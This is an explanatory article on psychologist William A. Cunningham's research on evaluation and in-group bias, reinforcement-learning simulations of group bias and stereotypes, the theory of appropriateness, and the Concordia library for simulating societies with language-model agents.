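# William A. Cunningham on social norms, appropriateness and generative-AI agents

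## Cunningham's career and his research on evaluation and group bias

William A. Cunningham is a social psychologist at the University of Toronto. He studies how people come to judge things and each other as good or bad, and why they favour members of their own group. He also works with Joel Leibo, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, on artificial systems that learn or imitate social behaviour. In their joint papers, they argue that an AI system should fit the norms of the setting where it acts, because people share no single set of values for it to adopt. Their argument concerns alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals or values people intend it to have.

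Cunningham's simulations of group bias use reinforcement learning to train agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it. An agent tries actions, and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely next time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train in one shared environment, so each must learn about others that are still learning. The papers on appropriateness, and on the simulation software Concordia, concern language models. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a very large body of text to continue a text in a likely way.

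Cunningham received his doctorate in social and cognitive neuroscience from Yale in 2003, according to the *William Cunningham* page of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Academic Tree's *William A. Cunningham* entry lists Mahzarin Banaji and Marcia Johnson as his supervisors. He taught at the University of Toronto from 2004 to 2006 and at Ohio State from 2006 to 2012, according to the Rotman School's *William Cunningham* page, and then evidently returned to Toronto. His group there, SocialAI, builds neural-network models of cooperation and competition within and between groups. The university's *William Cunningham* profile also lists cross-appointments in computer science and at the Vector Institute.

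His connection to Google DeepMind is less clear. The December 2024 appropriateness paper lists no DeepMind affiliation for him, but a May 2025 paper that argues against aligning AI to one set of values does. His profiles at the university, the Vector Institute and the Rotman School mention no post at the company. In June 2023 he and Leibo gave a joint talk at a conference of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. The institute's report on the talk, Ayad's *Can we reverse engineer our social behaviour using AI?*, gives a DeepMind affiliation only for Leibo.

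Each person's contribution to the joint papers also has to be partly inferred. Leibo leads most of the AI papers. In Ayad's report, Cunningham explains the pair's simulation of in-group bias, and Leibo explains a simulation of over-harvesting. A later study of stereotypes comes entirely from Toronto's psychology department and lists Cunningham last, a position that in psychology usually marks the head of the laboratory.

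### Evaluation and the brain

In *Attitudes and evaluations* (2007), Cunningham and Zelazo proposed the iterative reprocessing model, in which a single system runs in loops. Many psychologists have instead explained the gap between the attitudes people report and their split-second reactions by assuming two systems, one fast and unconscious and the other slow and deliberate, each with its own store of attitudes.

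The model depends on a distinction between an attitude, which is a fairly stable set of ideas about whether something is good or bad, and an evaluation, which is a person's appraisal of it at a given moment. The first pass through the system produces a rough evaluation, based on the parts of the attitude that come to mind most easily, and a tendency to approach or avoid the thing. This result feeds into further cycles, each of which can add detail about the thing itself, the context and the person's current goals, and can change which parts of the attitude are active. Cunningham and Zelazo give the example of someone with mixed feelings about Bill Clinton. If the favourable side is active at first, the person is more likely to see Clinton as a great president than as an adulterer in the next cycle, and the evaluation shifts accordingly.

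How many cycles of evaluation a person runs depends on ability, motive and time. People want to reduce the mismatch between their evaluation and the world, but they also want to save effort. "Automatic" and "reflective" evaluation are therefore two ends of a scale measured by the number of cycles. Cunningham and Zelazo assign the first cycle largely to the amygdala, a small brain structure that responds to emotionally charged things, and later cycles increasingly to regions of the prefrontal cortex involved in holding rules and goals in mind. The amygdala stays involved throughout and receives richer information with each cycle.

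Part of the evidence came from an experiment Cunningham had run at Yale, reported in *Separable Neural Components in the Processing of Black and White Faces* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2004). The researchers scanned 20 White participants while showing them photographs of Black and White faces for either 30 or 525 milliseconds. An abstract picture appeared before and after each face to keep participants from noticing the shorter exposures. Participants only had to press a button to show which side of the screen something had appeared on. The researchers excluded four people who moved too much and three who thought they had glimpsed faces in the short trials, leaving 13.

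When faces were shown for 30 milliseconds, the right amygdala responded more strongly to Black faces than to White ones. This difference was larger in people who showed more bias (r = 0.79) on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair faces of each race with good and bad words. At 525 milliseconds, the amygdala difference was no longer significant, and several frontal regions associated with conflict and control responded more to Black faces. In two of those regions, this response was greater in participants whose amygdala difference shrank more between the short and long exposures. All 13 participants had disagreed with prejudiced statements and said they personally wanted to respond without bias, so Cunningham and colleagues interpreted the pattern as deliberate processing that restrains an automatic reaction.

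That reading goes somewhat beyond the data. A correlation of 0.79 among 13 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9, and the link between frontal activity and the smaller amygdala response is itself a correlation. Cunningham and Zelazo later called the study preliminary evidence for their model, which seems right. Chekroud, Everett and colleagues (2014) also objected, in *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, that African American participants in another laboratory's study had shown a stronger amygdala response to African American faces too. If the brain were simply sorting faces into "us" and "them", those participants should have shown the reverse. Chekroud and colleagues proposed that the amygdala response reflects a culturally learned association between Black men and threat.

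A 2008 study by Jay Van Bavel, Dominic Packer and Cunningham separated group membership from race. As Chekroud and colleagues describe it, participants learned which of 24 faces belonged to each of two artificial teams, both with equal numbers of Black and White faces, and then sorted the faces by team or by race in a brain scanner. Amygdala activity did not differ significantly by race, but it was higher for faces from the participant's own team, although the team had existed only since the start of the experiment. This result fits better with other work reported by Cunningham and Zelazo, in which amygdala activity tracked the emotional strength of both good and bad things, than with the idea that the amygdala responds to outsiders as threats.

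In a related behavioural study, White students on mixed-race teams showed no bias against Black teammates on a computer test. In Ohio State News' *Racial biases fade away toward members of your own group*, Cunningham says that team members were judging people by team and not by race. This was true only of teammates, as the same students still showed bias against Black members of the opposing team.

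### Group bias in agents that learn from scratch

Experiments on people cannot settle whether we are born with a tendency to favour our own group, even one we joined an hour ago, because every participant arrives with years of experience of groups. Cunningham has therefore run the experiment on agents with no such experience. This approach fits a preference he described in *Wil Cunningham*, an episode of the podcast Circle of Willis, where he said he was "very dissatisfied with very simple A causes B explanations" but saw complexity as a stage on the way to finding the right few components.

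In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) trained eight red agents and eight blue ones, each with its own neural network that began with random connections. The agents moved around a two-dimensional world, seeing only the coloured pixels around them, and gathered red, green or blue resources. When one agent interacted with another, the reward depended on how well their collections matched. The game multiplied the two agents' holdings of each colour and added the results. An agent with only four green items earned a reward proportional to twelve when it met one with three green items, and nothing when it met one with only red items. The agents' own colour did not affect the reward.

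The agents differed in their experience. In the standard set-up, an agent spent about half its episodes only among agents of its own colour and half in a mixed world with six agents of one colour and two of the other. At intervals, the researchers copied an agent, switched off the copy's learning, and let it choose between a motionless red agent and a motionless blue one. Agents preferred their own colour. This preference appeared early and faded with further training. It was strongest in agents that had never met the other colour, and it was weaker when the mixed world contained more agents of the other colour.

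This happens because the agents learn about the more common colour first. An agent must discover that approaching another agent brings a reward, and it has more chances to do so with the colour it meets more often. For a time, its network therefore responds well to one colour and poorly to the other, even though both would bring the same reward. The gap closes as the agent has more encounters.

Several variations support this account:

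- When every episode contained only one colour of resource, so that neither group could develop a habit of collecting something different, the bias remained.
- When the two groups were similar shades of purple, the bias shrank.
- When a wall kept the groups apart but in view of each other, the bias was very high. Seeing the other group did nothing to reduce it; the agents needed rewarding encounters.
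- When the layout put most agents in cells where the only possible partner was of the other colour, the bias disappeared.

Köster and colleagues introduce their idea partly through the mere exposure effect, the finding that people come to like things simply because they have seen them often. The wall result is slightly at odds with this effect, because exposure without reward did not help the agents.

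A further experiment examined how well agents could tell individuals apart. Each agent now carried one distinctive pixel, and each group had one bad partner that froze both agents for longer than usual when they met. Agents learned to avoid the bad partner in both groups when the delay was very long, and in neither when it was short. At intermediate delays, they identified the bad partner more readily among agents of their own colour. Across 13 training runs, a larger gap in this skill was associated with a larger group bias (r = 0.63, and 0.58 when the pixel was harder to see). Köster and colleagues interpret this as over-generalisation, in which an agent that cannot identify the one bad member of a group avoids the whole group.

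The study shows that unequal experience can produce in-group bias in a learner without a need to belong, self-esteem or an instinct for coalitions, but it does not show that people lack such motives. Ayad, reporting on the 2023 talk, wrote that the result "possibly" refutes innate explanations, whereas Köster and colleagues conclude only that innate motives are unnecessary and add that they probably play a part. The more careful conclusion is the right one, because showing that one cause is enough does not establish which causes are at work in people.

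The simulation also differs from the human finding that prompted it. Van Bavel, Packer and Cunningham's participants favoured their new team with almost no experience of either team, while the agents became biased only after a great deal of unequal experience. Köster and colleagues suggest that people carry over habits learned in real groups. This is plausible, but the simulation did not test it because the agents never faced a brand-new group. The fading of the agents' bias is also weak evidence that bias would fade in human societies, because the agents could not permanently avoid each other and both colours always gave equal rewards. Even under these conditions, agents raised on an even mix of partners came to interact more with their own colour once the researchers placed them among biased agents.

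*Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a biased choice changes what the other side is like, which it did not do in the previous game. Its agents gather wood or stone and sell it to a "market decider", a separate neural network that must guess which of the two each agent has brought. A sale goes through only if the guess is right. Choppers succeed at gathering wood 75% of the time and stone 25% of the time, miners have the reverse rates, and a third kind of agent specialises in building houses. The decider sees a 16-digit code that identifies each agent, while the agents see only their own holdings.

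When the codes had nothing to do with skill, the decider learned each agent individually, and its guesses matched their skills 95% of the time. Gelpí and colleagues then turned three of the digits into a group label. In a "wood" group, half the agents were choppers, a quarter miners and a quarter builders. The decider still had enough information to learn each agent individually, but the label was quicker to learn, and it began to expect wood from the whole group. The miners in that group adapted, gathering the resource they were good at about 21 percentage points less often than agents in the first study. Their rewards also fell compared with that study, while the majority's rose.

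Each sale takes two units and earns one point. Leaving houses aside, a miner who can sell stone needs on average fewer than four turns per point. If the decider always expects wood, stone earns nothing, so the miner switches to wood, even though it gathers wood badly and needs about nine turns per point. Each wood sale then confirms the decider's guess. The miner cannot observe its own label, so the stereotype affects it only through which sales succeed.

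The effect grew with the size of the population, because learning about agents one by one takes longer in a larger population, while learning about the group label does not. With 30 agents, the decider still judged most of the minority by their real skill, but with 600 it judged them almost entirely by group.

Next the researchers replaced the agents a fifth at a time with newcomers whose skills had no connection to the label. The stereotype grew stronger instead of disappearing. The decider already expected wood from one group and stone from the other, and the newcomers learned to comply. After five rounds none of the original agents remained, and the researchers replaced the decider too. The new decider had never seen a real difference between the groups, but it learned the old stereotype from agents who were acting it out. By then, total rewards were clearly lower than before the replacements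 began.

Gelpí and colleagues also recruited 447 people to play the same game online, either as an agent or as the decider, against recorded behaviour from one of the simulations. Those playing agents were all in the position of the misjudged minority or an equivalent group, and when the market expected the wrong resource from them, they increasingly brought that resource. Those playing the decider based their guesses on group membership. When they watched the fully replaced population, they overestimated the share of each group that had its supposed skill by 19 percentage points, and 41% of them called this world fair, while 13% called it unfair. Support for social hierarchy and for the existing order did not meaningfully predict how much a person stereotyped. People who scored high on a social-justice scale distinguished less between majority and minority, but only because they made more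 mistakes about the majority.

The paper's abstract describes human behaviour as generating a comparable feedback loop, but the experiment tested the two halves of the loop separately. People conformed to recorded expectations, and other people formed expectations from recorded conduct, but no participant's choices reached another participant. Finding both halves makes a full human loop likely but does not demonstrate one.

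### Links to the later work on AI

Some connections between this psychology and the AI research are explicit. Köster and colleagues cite the 2008 team study among the human findings their simulation addresses, and discuss their method alongside earlier simulations, some by Köster and Leibo, in which agents learned norms from punishment. Gelpí and colleagues describe role stereotypes as conventions, and "convention" is also a central term in the theory of appropriateness. The Varsity, the University of Toronto's student newspaper, wrote that the work presented at the 2023 talk had implications for aligning AI with human values. Köster and colleagues themselves offer their method as a tool for social psychology.

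Other connections are inferred from similar content. In the iterative reprocessing model, evaluations depend on context and goals, much as proper conduct depends on the setting in the theory of appropriateness. But the model describes one person's judgement of good and bad, while the theory concerns what a community approves or disapproves of. The words "implicit" and "explicit" also have different meanings when applied to attitudes and to norms. In the psychology of attitudes, they distinguish quick, unnoticed evaluations from considered ones. Explicit norms are those that people can state as rules, and implicit norms are those that they follow but cannot put into a standard form.

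In the stereotype study, newcomers did what was rewarded under existing precedent. This preserved a division of labour that no longer matched anyone's skills and left the population poorer. The result suggests that an AI system that learns to fit the conventions around it could pick up harmful ones along with the useful ones.

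## How appropriateness guides human behaviour

The agents in the stereotype study conformed because a market rewarded them for it. People also conform without any apparent reward of this kind, for instance in how loudly they talk indoors. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) try to explain such behaviour in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Cunningham is the fifth of fourteen authors. They define appropriateness as what guides a person's conduct, dress and speech by prescribing or forbidding it in a given setting. They see it as part of the answer to the political question of how people who disagree can live together, and they model the person it guides as something close to a language model.

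### Five facts about appropriateness

The theory aims to explain five regularities:

- Appropriateness depends on context. Someone may joke harshly about their own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily gives offence.
- It is often arbitrary. English speakers answer the phone with "hello", and another word would do just as well if everyone used it.
- It usually works automatically. People lower their voices when they enter a building, without thinking about it.
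- It changes, sometimes fast. Smoking in public lost its acceptability quickly, partly because bystanders showed their disapproval.
- It is tied to sanctioning, which means any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. A man who uses an ethnic slur in a bar may get a rebuke from an acquaintance outside the group he insulted.

Arbitrary norms can matter a great deal to the people who hold them. Christian dissenters once accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers they used to make the sign of the cross. People also cannot always act automatically, as Leibo and colleagues illustrate with a story from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, stranded overnight in Dallas, phones an old college friend without hesitation. In Tokyo she would hesitate to phone Kisho, a former exchange student she knew equally well, because she could not tell how he would take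 an unexpected call.

The link with sanctioning differs from the rest of the list because Leibo and colleagues include sanctioning in their definition of a norm. They acknowledge that this part of their explanation therefore follows from the definition.

### How a person makes a decision

The model takes its outline from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. In it, a person works out what kind of situation they are in and what kind of person they are, then does what such a person does in such a situation. Leibo and colleagues claim only that it is useful to model people as if they went through these steps explicitly, not that they actually do.

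Their simulated person, or actor, has a prediction model, $p$, which is a neural network that works like a language model, and a memory, $M_t$, which stores past episodes as text. It also has a global workspace, $\mathbf{z}_t$, a temporary collection of information relevant to the current choice, which the actor rebuilds for each observation. The workspace consists of "assemblies", short pieces of text that each represent a perception, a recollection, a goal or a plan.

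When an observation $o_t$ arrives at time $t$, the workspace contains nothing else: $\mathbf{z}_t^{(0)} = (o_t)$. The actor then adds assemblies one by one, until there are $K$ of them. One way is to search its memory. A function $\phi^Q$ turns the workspace so far into a search query, $x = \phi^Q(\mathbf{z}_t^{(k-1)})$, and the memory that most resembles $x$, on some measure of similarity $S$, becomes the new assembly:

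$$z_t^{(k)} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m \in M_t} S(m, x)$$ Alternatively, the actor can infer an assembly with a summary function, $q_k$, which puts a question to the prediction model:

$$z_t^{(k)} \sim q_k(\cdot \mid \mathbf{z}_t^{(k-1)}) := p(\cdot \mid \phi_k^Z(\mathbf{z}_t^{(k-1)}))$$

The function $\phi_k^Z$ phrases the question, such as how Alice is feeling, and the sign $\sim$ means that the actor samples an answer according to the probabilities in $p$. A last summary function, the policy $\pi$, asks what to do, and the answer is the action $a_t$:

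$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathbf{z}_t^{(K)}) := p(\cdot \mid \phi^{\pi}(\mathbf{z}_t^{(K)}))$$

The actor then stores a record of the whole episode:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{\phi^M(\mathbf{z}_t)\}$$

Leibo and colleagues call the basic operation predictive pattern completion, which means choosing what to do by continuing a sequence in a likely way. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. One assembly adds that she is hungry, and another adds that she likes apples. From these, the policy predicts a likely next step, which is that Alice eats the apple. Because the actor is playing Alice, this prediction is also her decision.

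Different memories lead to a different action. If Alice recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple, she probably eats the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden has the same effect here, but it would also come to mind on many other occasions. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) also includes a case with a plate instead of the banana. Alice needs no memory to stop her from eating the plate, because $p$ already contains that common sense.

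Knowledge can move from memory into the network $p$. When someone retrieves the same information often enough, it consolidates, becoming part of the network's connection strengths. Deleting the memory would change the person's behaviour before consolidation but not after. Leibo and colleagues compare the memory store to the hippocampus and the network to the neocortex, since people with hippocampal damage keep old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.

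In the 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues also use the model to explain the difference between quick judgement and deliberation. A quick judgement is a short continuation, and deliberation is a long one. They credit Cunningham and Zelazo's iterative reprocessing model with a similar idea. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Someone asked for the price of the ball is likely to answer "ten cents" immediately, but usually needs several steps to reach the correct answer, five cents. More steps do not always help. In experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people who were good with numbers could be especially good at explaining away figures that contradicted their politics. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a political identity, once active in the workspace, steers every later step of the reasoning.

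### Doing without utility

Economists and reinforcement-learning researchers usually model an agent as estimating what each option would bring and choosing the one with the highest expected value. The modeller decides beforehand what the agent values. In the pattern-completion model, the actor has no quantity to maximise. A goal such as getting rich is just another piece of text in the workspace that makes some continuations more likely.

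Leibo and colleagues do not deny that incentives affect people, but they argue that pattern completion can reproduce anything a utility theory can. If the workspace contains a sentence stating that the goal is to maximise $r$, a powerful enough $p$ will continue with the action that does so. They also argue that their theory is simpler, because the modeller need not invent a reward function, and they use it to explain where tastes come from. Someone with many happy memories of Mongolian folk music infers that they are the kind of person who likes it, and chooses it again. On the forum LessWrong, Leibo writes that he believes values are also caused by social conventions, norms and institutions. The 2026 paper extends the argument to rationality. It describes weighing expected consequences as a procedure that some communities teach and enforce, as when reviewers reject an economist's paper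 for violating the axioms of the field.

The argument from simplicity is the weaker of the two. The theory drops the reward function but keeps a network that must contain most of a culture's common sense. Leibo and colleagues answer that a reward-based theory would also need such a network. That is true of a rival theory meant to simulate whole people, but a small game-theoretic model can use a handful of numbers to explain why everyone drives on the same side of the road. Leibo and colleagues also concede that their theory suggests no immediate role for dopamine, whereas reward-based theories have a well-known account of it.

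The theory has a clearer advantage where a person's motives conflict. Someone choosing a holiday might prefer the beach to the mountains as a health-conscious person, the mountains to a foreign city as an adventurer, and the city to the beach as an intellectual. These preferences form a circle, so no single utility scale can represent them. Leibo and colleagues treat the person as a kind of committee, in which the situation usually makes one identity most prominent. They therefore find Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, much less troubling for individuals than for democracies, since everyone already knows that individuals are inconsistent.

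The same account points to a possible cause of polarisation. People tend to mention only their first choice ("this is how we do it here") and seldom give a full ranking. If half of someone's groups rank three actions A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, the person hears only about A and C. They never learn that every group would accept B over its last choice.

### From convention to norm

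Leibo and colleagues base their definition of a norm on convention, a term they take from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Decorating in red and green at Christmas is a convention, but a carpenter's technique that apprentices copy because it works is not.

The formal version of this definition is stated in terms of a hypothetical edit to a person's memory. The operation $R_f^{a \to a'}(m, o, c)$ takes the memories $m$ in which people responded to observation $o$ in context $c$ with action $a$, and changes the action to $a'$ in a fraction $f$ of them. An actor is sensitive to convention if changing all of them makes the actor more likely to choose $a'$ than $a$, and if the probability of $a'$ rises steadily with $f$. For example, a convention-sensitive person would start greeting people with "duck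 duck duck" if it replaced every "hello" in their memory.

Every convention has a scope, the set of people who reproduce it. The scope may be as narrow as two friends or "generic", covering a large population of strangers.

Sanctions work through memory too. Let $m'$ be a person's memory after it has gained an episode in which someone met action $a$ with disapproval. The person is sensitive to that sanction if

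$$p(a \mid z(o, m')) < p(a \mid z(o, m))$$

so that $a$ becomes less likely. The person need not have been the target. Someone who complains to a friend about the prime minister's behaviour teaches the friend how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears of it. This is the main difference from punishment in reinforcement learning, which acts on the agent that receives it. Convention also settles which actions count as disapproval. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, living among Inuit people in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings about showing emotion in public until her hosts resorted to stronger ones.

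In the 2026 paper, a sanction is any socially caused information that lowers the probability of an action in this way. This definition seems too broad, because a friend's warning that some berries are poisonous would count, even though it expresses no disapproval of anyone.

A behaviour is a norm when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, generic in scope, encourages it or discourages its opposite. The behaviour itself need not be conventional. Good carpentry, for example, can be a norm because people conventionally praise it, even though carpenters work well for practical reasons.

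How close to stand to someone is a norm under this definition, since strangers broadly agree about what is too close. The distance varies by culture. Sussman and Rosenfeld found that Japanese people sat farther apart in conversation than Venezuelans, with Americans in between. But when asked for the rule, people within one community give different figures or answer with a gesture, so Leibo and colleagues class it as an implicit norm.

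Leibo and colleagues class written laws as explicit norms, but their definition implies that a law is not a norm if nobody minds when people break it. A law doesn't need police to enforce it. In medieval Iceland, courts decided who was guilty, but victims had to collect the fine themselves or sell the right to someone stronger. A law can also conflict with an implicit norm, as when the speed limit is 65 miles per hour and everyone drives at 75.

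Friends who alternate paying for dinner fall outside the definition. One of them may well resent paying twice in a row, but whose turn it is depends on their shared history, and strangers have no opinion on it. Leibo and colleagues call this relationship-based appropriateness. A single person can change it, for example by ruining the friendship, whereas only collective action can change a norm. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because strangers may well agree that friends in general should reciprocate.

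A widespread habit that nobody sanctions is at most a convention. If the neighbours would not mind purple Christmas lights, red and green lights are a convention but not a norm. It is hard to show that nobody sanctions a habit, because Leibo and colleagues count smiles, frowns and gossip as sanctions, and a researcher who looks closely enough will probably find some mild disapproval. Their definition therefore needs a threshold for how much disapproval makes a norm, but they do not give one.

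### Implicit and explicit norms in conflict

A person has to recall an explicit norm into the workspace and reason from it, while an implicit norm is already part of $p$. Leibo and colleagues use this difference to explain what the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Haidt's participants condemned harmless private acts, such as cleaning one's toilet with the national flag, but could not defend their verdict. When each reason they offered failed, they laughed or stuttered and kept their opinion. On this theory, an implicit norm produced the judgement, and the search for reasons was a separate, later task.

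When norms conflict, people usually follow the implicit one if nobody is watching. In public, they tend to follow whichever norm carries the more serious sanctions, so a law can change their behaviour. They may at first obey a new law only when someone might enforce it, but with enough repetition the rule consolidates and they come to follow it when they are alone.

Some evidence from brain injury fits this account. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies behind the eyes, may make sexual remarks to research staff, but they can behave properly if they concentrate. They seem to have lost the automatic guidance but kept the ability to follow a rule. Leibo and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that implicit norms reside in that region.

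### Moral language and the way norms change

In this theory, calling something moral or immoral is a form of sanctioning. A speaker who calls an action moral asserts that the community approves of it and disapproves of the alternative. The speaker also claims that the norm applies very widely and is important enough to override others. Leibo and colleagues call this moralisation. They point out that moralised norms are often less universal than they sound, since some groups condemn theft from members but permit theft from outsiders. They leave open whether a few norms, such as limits on harm, are necessary for every lasting society.

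This account fits people who enforce a norm better than it fits people who oppose one. Someone who called slavery immoral in a slave-owning society was surely not reporting that the community disapproved of it. One could reply that the speaker was appealing to a different community, or hoped to create one, but then moral language does more than express existing approval.

Norms change in several ways. Legislatures and courts can change laws deliberately because legal systems include rules for doing so. Proverbs, the other kind of explicit norm, have no such procedure and last because they are memorable. Implicit norms change as people copy each other's sanctions. The more often people see others disapprove of something, the more they disapprove of it themselves.

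This feedback can make norms change suddenly. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, once a minority committed to a new convention passed about 25% of the group, the whole group adopted it. Norms can also change quickly when many people privately dislike them and then discover that opposing them is less risky than they feared. Laws can change public opinion as well as reflect it. American states legalised gay marriage at different times, and Ofosu and colleagues used these differences to show that legalisation itself changed attitudes.

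### Unjust norms and dissent

None of these mechanisms favours good norms over bad ones. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this, giving slavery as an example of a social order whose practices people once considered appropriate. They also cite research by Linda Babcock and colleagues, which found that women volunteered for thankless office tasks more often than men, were asked to do them more often, and accepted more of the requests. Leibo and colleagues list doing one's share of administrative work as one way appropriateness makes people cooperate, so the same norm can help an organisation while burdening the women who work there. Their theory describes how such a norm persists but provides no standard for judging whether it is a good one.

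People sometimes break a norm on purpose because they have decided it should go. Leibo and colleagues mention Rosa Parks, who refused in 1955 to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Pattern completion can account for her refusal, because Parks was a civil-rights activist as well as a passenger, and an activist in her situation might well refuse. The 2026 paper makes the same point more generally in reply to the charge that the theory turns people into mere conformists: everyone belongs to several overlapping communities, and their identities take shape in context.

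The reply works best where dissenters already have a tradition to draw on. For someone with no such precedent, Leibo and colleagues can say only that $p$ sometimes blends influences into behaviour that none of them suggested. They also hold that reasoning does not directly dislodge an implicit norm, but that a good argument can spread, and people who hear it often enough may absorb it. Most minds may change this way, but this does not explain why Parks acted as an activist that day when other passengers with similar convictions stayed silent. The theory has no rule for predicting which identity will prevail.

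### Whether the theory can be tested

Leibo and colleagues believe that their theory and the reward-based theories are both general enough to account for all the facts. If so, observing behaviour cannot show which is right, and a modeller who can choose what is in an actor's memory can explain almost any action after the fact.

Some of their evidence does seem better at distinguishing their theory from its rivals. In the 2026 paper they cite a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, who make effective hunting bows without understanding some of the trade-offs in the design. Many explained their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way. This counts against the idea that the makers calculate consequences, but not against habit-based reward learning, which Leibo and colleagues list among the rival theories and which needs no such calculation. A better test is to distract people with a demanding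 second task. If explicit norms need a long chain of thought and implicit norms do not, the task should disrupt only the explicit ones. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla found roughly this pattern, as people under mental load stopped producing rationalisations but kept their moral judgements. However, theories with separate fast and slow systems predict much the same result.

Outside researchers have apparently not yet published a critique of the human theory. Cunningham and his co-authors have continued to develop it. *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, a running index of the series, lists two later papers on human behaviour, both from 2026. One is the paper on norms of rationality already described. The other, *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), applies the theory to luxury goods.

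Cross and colleagues simulated five days in the lives of a group of people, each run by a language model. Each day the simulated people shopped in a market and then went on first dates, where they could see what the other person was wearing. With the dates, demand for status goods rose and drove up prices. Demand for one collectible toy even grew as its price went up. Without the dates, prices stayed flat and the agents bought far fewer status goods. The effect also appeared with invented brands, so the language model's knowledge of famous names cannot fully explain it. When the researchers held the initial prices fixed, status purchases rose further, which suggests that social influence drove the demand rather than high prices.

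The experiment could have failed, which makes it a stronger test than explaining known facts. But its agents were built to complete patterns, and they had learned from text in which people constantly admire and covet each other's clothes. They could still draw on that general script even though the brands were invented. The result shows that pattern completion can produce a craze for luxury goods, but not whether human crazes arise in the same way.

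## Concordia and the simulation of societies with language-model agents

A simulation like the one of luxury shopping needs software to track where people are, what they have seen and what their actions cause. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, an open-source code library for building such simulations. Social scientists have long used agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow rules that the researcher wrote, and the researcher watches what patterns emerge. In Concordia, a language model largely replaces those rules. It produces each person's behaviour and drives the Game Master, a program that simulates the world around them and is named after the storyteller in games such as Dungeons and Dragons.

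Cunningham is the seventh of ten authors on the founding Concordia paper, which appeared in December 2023 and lists his affiliation as Toronto. He also co-authored the July 2025 paper on the library's redesign and a 2026 paper on creating varied simulated people. He is not a main author of the December 2025 paper on a public contest that used Concordia.

### One turn in a simulated election

One example in the original release simulates election day in an invented town called Riverbend. Alice and Bob are running for mayor, Charlie spreads false stories about Alice, and two other residents simply vote. Suppose that one of these residents, Dana, is about to act, and that the researcher tracks a single variable, the number of votes for Alice. The turn runs as follows:

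1. The Game Master sends Dana's agent an observation in plain English, for example that the polls are open and that Charlie is telling people Alice took a bribe. The agent stores it in memory.
2. The agent searches its memory for relevant entries, because a whole life story would not fit into one prompt. It might find that Dana has known Alice for years.
3. The agent's components, which are modules that each keep a short text about one aspect of Dana, update those texts using the memories and the language model. The simplest design has three components, each with a question from March and Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? The answers might be that a rumour is going round on election day, that Dana distrusts gossip, and that such a person would ignore it.
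4. The agent joins these texts into one prompt, and the language model continues it with an action: Dana votes for Alice.
5. The Game Master checks whether Dana can do this, for instance whether she has already voted. If the vote is valid, the Game Master writes a statement of what happened, adds one to Alice's count, and sends observations to anyone who would have noticed.

The Game Master's ruling has the same mathematical form as an agent's choice. Let $\mathbf{z}_t$ be the current texts of the Game Master's components and $a_t$ the action that Dana attempts. The Game Master samples an event $e_t$ from the language model $p$, and then, with its components updated, an observation for each player $i$:

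$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{o}^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}))$$

The functions $f^e$ and $f^o$ turn the texts into prompts. Both steps apply predictive pattern completion to the town instead of to a person.

Ordinary code counts the votes, so Charlie's rumours can affect the tally only by changing how people vote. The language model determines most other things in Riverbend, such as who overhears whom, by predicting how such scenes usually go. The townspeople and the town therefore share whatever biases the model picked up from its training text.

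Researchers can also use components to build a psychological theory into an agent. Vezhnevets and colleagues sketch a version of Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, with separate components for whether the agent likes an action, whether most people approve of it, and how easy it would be. This part of the paper draws on research into attitudes, which is Cunningham's field.

### The redesign and its users

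The first Game Master already had components, but it was a different kind of program from the agents. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) presents a redesign in which agents and Game Master are both "entities". An entity is a name with a set of components, an arrangement common in video-game software. It can also represent a company or a court.

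Every entity can observe and act. When it acts, many components supply context and exactly one turns that context into an action. A researcher can replace that one component and leave the rest alone, to see how a different way of deciding changes behaviour. The Game Master can be modified in the same way, so a researcher could give Riverbend a different voting system without rewriting its residents. Separate "engines" determine whether entities act in turn, all at once or at any time.

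The redesign separates engineers, who write components, from designers, who combine them, often without writing new component code. Combining components still takes a good deal of programming. *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (United Nations University, 2026) announced the release of a web interface for people who do not write code, and reported that without it, even standard examples with two to four agents need 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python.

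Vezhnevets and colleagues expect three kinds of user, using categories adapted from an essay by Ron Edwards on role-playing games. An Evaluationist wants a fair test for comparing AI systems, a Dramatist wants a good story, and a Simulationist wants a faithful model of real social life. These aims conflict, so although the library can serve all three users, no single scenario can serve them equally well. For example, a Dramatist might let a character know about a future scandal to raise the tension, which would spoil an experiment on how rumours spread.

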